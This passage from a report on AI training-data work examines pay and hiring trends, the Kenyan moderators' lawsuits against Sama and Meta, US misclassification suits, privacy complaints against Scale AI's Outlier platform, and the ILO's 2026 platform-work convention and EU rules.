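Spending on expert work is growing. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December. However, some of Mercor's growth is business that Scale lost, and higher spending does not necessarily mean more workers. A vendor with $100,000 for wages can buy 6,250 hours of work at $16 an hour, or about 1,050 hours at $95. If it doubled its budget and switched entirely from $16 workers to $95 experts, it would buy about a third as many hours as before.

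Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations, and hiring across borders grew by 283% in 2025 from almost nothing. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* treated the American share of that count, 58%, as a share of the world's total. But Deel probably counted only workers hired through its own system, since Mercor alone claims 30,000 people a week and Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates.

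Basic labelling appears to be declining in the United States. Besides the job cuts, HireArt's figure for generalist pay is well below the $20 to $25 an hour in its earlier study, *What We Learned from Our AI Compensation Survey*, although the two studies may have sampled different people. Nobody publishes a worldwide count of basic labellers. In *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs* (Ananthu C U, 2026), Basu, who runs the Indian vendor iMerit, says that Indian workers can move into evaluating and overseeing models. She sells those services, so this is partly a sales pitch. The work is shifting from basic to expert tasks, but the total number of people doing it could be rising or falling.

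The shift also favours richer countries. Mercor told Fortune that 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States. Scale's Outlier offers experts $30 to $50 an hour, while a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who works for five platforms earns 5 to 25 cents a task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Being qualified is not always enough to get the better-paid work. In December 2026 Mercor advertised remote work for geophysicists at $80 to $90 an hour, but its advertisement on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, excluded applicants in more than 80 countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Venezuela. Mercor gave no reason.

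## Court cases, complaints and labour law

A client can set the rules of a job, measure how workers do it and end it without owing them any legal duty. Judges usually have to decide who the employer is before deciding whether it broke the law, so lawsuits over data work have produced detailed claims about who controls the work. Much of this material is one side's account, since complaints and petitions only make allegations. A judge may find some of them true, but a higher court can overturn that finding, and many cases settle without a decision on who was right.

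The best-documented cases are in Kenya and concern Facebook content moderators rather than people who label training data. But Sama did both kinds of work in Nairobi, so a ruling on who employed its moderators would matter to its labellers too.

### The moderators' cases against Sama and Meta

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama in Nairobi, and sued Sama and Meta there on 10 May 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* sets out his claims. He alleges that Sama advertised the job under names such as "call centre agent" without warning applicants about disturbing content, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. He also alleges irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union. The company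 denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

Motaung wants compensation for current and former Sama staff, and an order giving outsourced moderators the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees. Meta replies that it never employed him. His lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement during working hours.

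Sama then decided to stop moderating content and issued redundancy notices in January 2023. In March, 43 moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the vendor that was taking over the work, and the group later grew to about 185. They allege that the redundancies were a sham, made in retaliation for Motaung's case, and that Majorel was hiring replacements without considering them. According to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), the moderators held Meta responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Some earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

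Meta first tried to keep both cases out of Kenya's courts, arguing that it is a foreign company that neither resides nor trades there. In *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case. Meta appealed against that ruling and a similar one in the moderators' case, but Kenya's Court of Appeal (2024) dismissed both appeals on 20 September 2024. The rulings mean Meta can face trial in Kenya, but they don't establish that it employed anyone or caused any harm.

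### The "principal employer" ruling and why it fell

The most quoted decision in the litigation, *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, no longer stands. In it, Justice Ongaya found on 2 June 2023 that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent. His reasons are close to Richard Edwards's three elements of control. He found that Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, imposed the operating rules, supervised moderators with digital tools and based their pay on their measured performance. Sama recruited and trained people, ran the office and handled personnel matters.

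This finding has a serious weakness as evidence of who really controlled the work. Ongaya noted that the companies had given him little or no evidence about their relationship, and he did not have the outsourcing contract. He had also struck out affidavits from Meta and Majorel because their witnesses had not sworn them properly. He therefore relied heavily on the moderators' evidence and on inferences from the companies' conduct.

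The ruling was also only interim, meant to protect the moderators until trial. Ongaya stopped the redundancies and extended contracts that were about to expire. He barred Meta from using Majorel to replace the moderators while the case continued, and ordered proper medical and psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling".

The Court of Appeal set all of this aside in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), on the same day that it rejected Meta's jurisdiction appeals. It held that Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence. It left the trial to decide whether Sama was the only employer. The 2023 ruling is therefore not settled law, but the appeal did not clear Meta either.

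The companies' objections to the interim orders deserve some weight. Sama argued that the judge had extended contracts for a business it had left. Meta said that it couldn't change contracts it had not signed, or issue work permits to foreign moderators. Majorel complained that the orders had stopped its moderation business in Kenya and 25 other countries over a dispute between a competitor and that competitor's staff. It said that the orders, which protected the competitor's moderators, had led it to make more than 200 of its own workers redundant.

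### Where the Kenyan cases stand

Mediation failed in October 2023. DW's *Kenya* reports that in December the judge declined to hold Meta in contempt of court. Rulings in both cases were due in February 2026, but the court postponed them, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). On 27 April, allAfrica reported that the employment court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators. The summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) mentions no orders or findings, so it is not good evidence that a judge has decided who employed them. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

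Workers continue to file new claims. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a suit by 30 former moderators. Each is seeking 120 million shillings, or 2,000 months' pay at 60,000 shillings a month. This amount is the moderators' demand, not a court's assessment of the harm.

Kenya's government has an interest in the outcome because it wants to attract outsourcing companies. Otieno and colleagues report that someone raised Motaung's case with the president. In 2024 a bill in Kenya's Senate proposed to make the outsourcing company, rather than its client, liable for workers' claims. This would give clients the certainty they want, but workers would have no claim against the client, which has the most money and the most influence over the job.

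A lead firm can eliminate jobs at a supplier by ending a contract, without dismissing anyone itself. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because it had lost another contract with Meta. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work there. As the employer, Sama then issued the redundancy notices that Kenyan law requires.

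Much the same happened in Barcelona, where the vendor Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed a redundancy package. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a smaller union, FIST, sued both companies and asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs. FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those affected had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. To prove retaliation, the workers would need evidence of why Meta ended the contract, because losing it is enough to explain Telus's redundancies.

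### Suits over employee status in the United States

American data workers have mostly gone to court over whether they are employees, because independent contractors have no right to the federal minimum wage. Federal courts look at how far a worker depends on the company in practice. Under California's stricter test, a worker is generally an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of her own. A company that sells labelled data would struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business, even if its labellers choose their hours freely. A university that posts a survey on a platform would find this much easier.

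In 2012 workers sued CrowdFlower, claiming that they were employees and that it owed them the minimum wage. CrowdFlower agreed to pay about $585,000, and a federal judge approved the settlement in 2015. The court never ruled on whether the workers were employees, so the case set no precedent for people on other platforms.

Two former contractors sued Scale AI in California, one in December 2024 and the other in January 2025, alleging that the company had misclassified and underpaid them. Another suit in January 2025 alleged that Scale had exposed workers to disturbing material without adequate protection. Scale denied wrongdoing. In May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into whether Scale complied with wage law, but this was not a finding that it did. In the same month, a worker brought a similar misclassification suit against Surge AI. By mid-2025 none of these suits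 had produced a ruling on employee status.

Contracts can prevent such rulings. Many platforms require workers to bring disputes individually, in private arbitration, and the US Supreme Court upheld such terms for employees in 2018. A worker whom a vendor underpaid by $300 is unlikely to pursue a claim alone. A lack of judgments against vendors is therefore weak evidence that they classify workers correctly.

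### The complaints about tracking on Outlier

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used data protection law, which covers people whether or not they are employees. On 27 October 2026 it filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern Outlier, the platform on which Scale uses more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

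Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters account of the allegations. Up to 19 trackers allegedly follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports noyb's allegation that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Noyb also alleges that Scale left requests for personal data unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

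Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by 3 November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). DiPLab helped bring the complaints and also supplied technical evidence, so its findings need an independent check. Regulators can do this because they have the power to demand the company's records.

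Workers' agreement may not make the tracking lawful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people must give consent freely, and European regulators doubt that workers can do so when they would lose their income by refusing. Scale might rely on other legal grounds. Identity checks have an obvious purpose, because people sell and share accounts, and a client who pays for a doctor's judgement wants to know that a doctor gave it. It is much less clear why Scale would need an advertising pixel to check someone's work.

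The keystroke records, if regulators confirm them, will be good evidence of close monitoring on a platform that calls its workers freelancers. They would also support van Doorn and Badger's claim that platforms take data about work as well as the work itself, but only if Scale used or sold the records for something beyond assigning and checking tasks. A data protection ruling could end the tracking without making the workers employees or raising their pay.

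### What Convention No. 193 requires

On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted its first international labour standard devoted to platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The fullest account so far is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, by the labour lawyer De Stefano (2026). He discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and wrote a draft convention for the International Trade Union Confederation. His readings are careful, but he tends to interpret ambiguous wording in workers' favour.

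The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and few, if any, are likely to have done so in the six months since the vote. Uruguay was the first country to ratify the ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment, a year after its adoption. Delegates also did not finish the planned Recommendation, a non-binding companion text that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

#### Intermediaries: articles 1 and 24

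The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a person or company that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request. An intermediary supplies the worker, either through contracts with both the worker and the platform or as part of a subcontracting chain between them. Under article 24, a state that permits intermediaries must divide responsibilities between them and the platforms. This should make it harder for two companies to each claim that the other owes the worker wages.

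But the chain in this definition runs from the platform down to the worker. A developer that buys finished labels from a platform is the "recipient or requestor", and article 24 does not require states to give it any responsibilities. Article 4 requires states to specify the health and safety responsibilities of platforms, workers and "other relevant actors". A government could include clients among these actors, but it doesn't have to.

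Article 2 also lets a government exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where they raise special problems of a substantial nature. The government must first consult employers and workers, then report its reasons to the ILO.

#### Employment status: article 9

States must take measures to ensure that workers are correctly classified, "guided mainly by the facts" about how they work and are paid. A contract clause calling a labeller self-employed should therefore not decide her status if the vendor sets her hours, methods and price. An ILO recommendation had contained this principle since 2006, but De Stefano says no ILO convention had included it before.

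Article 9 covers whether an employment relationship exists, but not who the employer is when several companies share control. In the Kenyan cases, nobody disputes that the moderators were employees, but the parties disagree about whether Meta employed them. The Convention would help much more with the American cases.

#### Pay: article 10

Platforms must pay what they owe in full and on time. Employees must also get at least their country's minimum wage, if it has one, not counting tips. For the self-employed, a state need only "give consideration" to a similar guarantee, so it can reject the idea and still comply.

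The amount a contractor is owed depends mostly on the contract. Suppose she labels 40 photographs in an hour at 3.75 cents each, and the vendor rejects four. She gets $1.35 instead of $1.50. If rejected work earns nothing under the contract, the vendor has paid everything it owes. The vendor also owes nothing for time she spends waiting for tasks unless the contract provides for it, because article 10 protects the agreed payment but doesn't require anyone to agree to pay for waiting.

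#### Automated decisions: articles 13 to 15

Platforms must tell both employees and contractors, before they start work, whether automated systems monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their working conditions and access to tasks. Article 14 also requires states to ensure "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with basic labour rights such as collective bargaining and freedom from discrimination.

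Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. She can also ask for a review if the system withholds money due to her, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement. For example, a labeller whose tasks suddenly stop could learn whether her accuracy score was the cause. That would partly reduce the opacity of the "black box", which Moore and Joyce thought other writers had exaggerated.

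The text requires "appropriate human involvement" and a review "as appropriate". De Stefano argues that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, since a second run of the same software would not be a real review. This reading is sensible, but a platform could argue for a weaker requirement. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated articles 14 and 15 in private, so there is little public record of what they meant. If a human manager removes someone because a client complained, article 15 may not apply, because no automated system made the decision.

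#### Whose law: article 19

Under the article, a worker's terms should "preferably" follow the law of the country where she does the work, but national laws and international agreements can provide otherwise. The article also refers to the contractual arrangements. De Stefano argues that this reference does not let a platform choose the law in its own standard terms. He relies partly on article 21, which gives workers easy access to fair dispute resolution. A contract that forced a labeller to bring a $50 claim in San Francisco would make that right useless. His argument from purpose is persuasive, but "preferably" was clearly a compromise.

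### A labeller in Nairobi

Suppose Kenya ratifies the Convention, and a woman in Nairobi labels photographs for a US developer through a vendor. Whether the Convention covers her depends first on how the vendor works. If software assigns her tasks, scores her answers and can lock her out, the vendor is probably a digital labour platform. If a supervisor hands out batches and checks them by hand, it may not be one, and she would then have to rely on ordinary Kenyan employment law.

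If the vendor does count as a platform, her protection depends heavily on whether she is an employee:

| Her problem | As the vendor's employee | As a contractor on the vendor's site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low pay | Firm right to the Kenyan minimum wage | No guaranteed minimum |
| Waiting for tasks | Depends on what Kenyan law and her contract count as working time | Unpaid unless the contract says otherwise |
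| Software suspends her | Explanation and review | Explanation and review, which the state may adapt to her status |
| Vendor calls her self-employed | A claim based on the facts of her work | The same claim, and more need of it |
| Contract names American law | Strong case for Kenyan law | Kenyan law "preferably", with more room for dispute |
| Developer ends the project | No claim against the developer under the articles on pay or automated decisions | The same |

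Even the firm right in the first row may do little to raise pay. In late 2024 Kenya set the monthly minimum for general labourers in Nairobi at about 16,000 shillings, a little over half of the lowest basic pay in the Teleperformance contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered. Unless Kenya puts labellers in a better-paid category, the Convention would require less than many vendors already pay.

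Article 5 gives workers the right to stop work that they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. De Stefano would apply this to online workers exposed to harmful content. But a courier in a storm could use the right more easily than a content moderator, because psychological harm may build up over months and a moderator may not be able to show that any one video was dangerous.

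To hold the developer liable, a data worker would have to show that Kenyan law makes it her employer or gives it some other duty to her. The moderators suing Meta are trying to establish something similar, and their victory on jurisdiction would help her bring such a case in Nairobi. If she won and the developer had no assets in Kenya, she might still need an American court to enforce the judgment.

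### Objections from employers and unions

Employers' organisations had argued for non-binding guidance instead of a convention. They said that platforms differ too much for one set of rules, and that giving self-employed people the protections of employees would make work less flexible and reduce the amount on offer. The second argument is serious for data work because clients can send data tasks, unlike taxi rides, to another country easily. But it applies mainly to rules that raise the price of labour, and less to rules such as having to tell workers why their accounts are closed, which cost platforms comparatively little.

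Employers also wanted to protect trade secrets, and article 24 requires states to safeguard platforms' commercially sensitive information. A vendor might use the article to hide a client's name or how it calculates a score. De Stefano says that negotiators, including Mexico's government, made clear that the clause should not become a blanket excuse for secrecy.

Many employers probably voted for the Convention. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, so employers normally cast about a quarter of the votes. Only 44 delegates voted against or abstained.

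Unions wanted more than the final text provides. De Stefano's draft for the International Trade Union Confederation set out procedures for consulting workers, assessing the effects of automated systems and bargaining over them. The final text requires only responsible use of these systems, from which De Stefano infers a duty to promote such bargaining. He concedes that some provisions are weaker than they should be. For example, platform workers must get social security on terms no worse than other workers with the same employment status, so a self-employed labeller in Kenya is entitled to little cover if other self-employed Kenyans have little.

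Campaigners in Kenya are pressing for national rules instead of waiting for international ones. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab, which works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, wants compensation for affected data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. National legislation could give clients duties that the Convention does not.

### European rules and the rest of the chain

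The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, has stronger rules on employment status than the Convention. When the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone, the law must presume that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, so the same freelancer could be classed as an employee in Spain but not in Austria.

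The directive's rules on software also protect the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Platforms may not collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, or process data about their emotional state. The directive bans identifying someone by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but it doesn't ban checking a person's face against their own earlier picture. Outlier's identity checks may therefore comply with the directive but still break the data protection rules noyb relies on.

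The directive covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An Outlier worker in Vienna can rely on it, but a Remotasks worker in Nairobi labelling data for the same European client can't.

For work outside the EU, the relevant law is the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them. In early 2026, the EU narrowed it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029.

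Business groups had complained that tracing every supplier was costly and put European companies at a disadvantage. The revised rules let a company concentrate on the parts of its supply chain where harm is most likely. Those could still include a labelling office in Nairobi, if the company recognises data work as a risk. Unions and human rights groups objected most to the loss of a common EU rule on civil liability. A regulator will be able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a labeller who wants compensation will need a national law that lets her sue.

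France already has such a law. Since 2017 its largest companies have had to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors, and people harmed by a failure to do so can claim damages. In 2019 the union federation UNI and the legal group Sherpa sent Teleperformance a formal notice under this law. A moderator at Teleperformance's Kenyan subsidiary may therefore be able to sue in Paris, but a Sama worker could do so only if Sama's client were a large French company.
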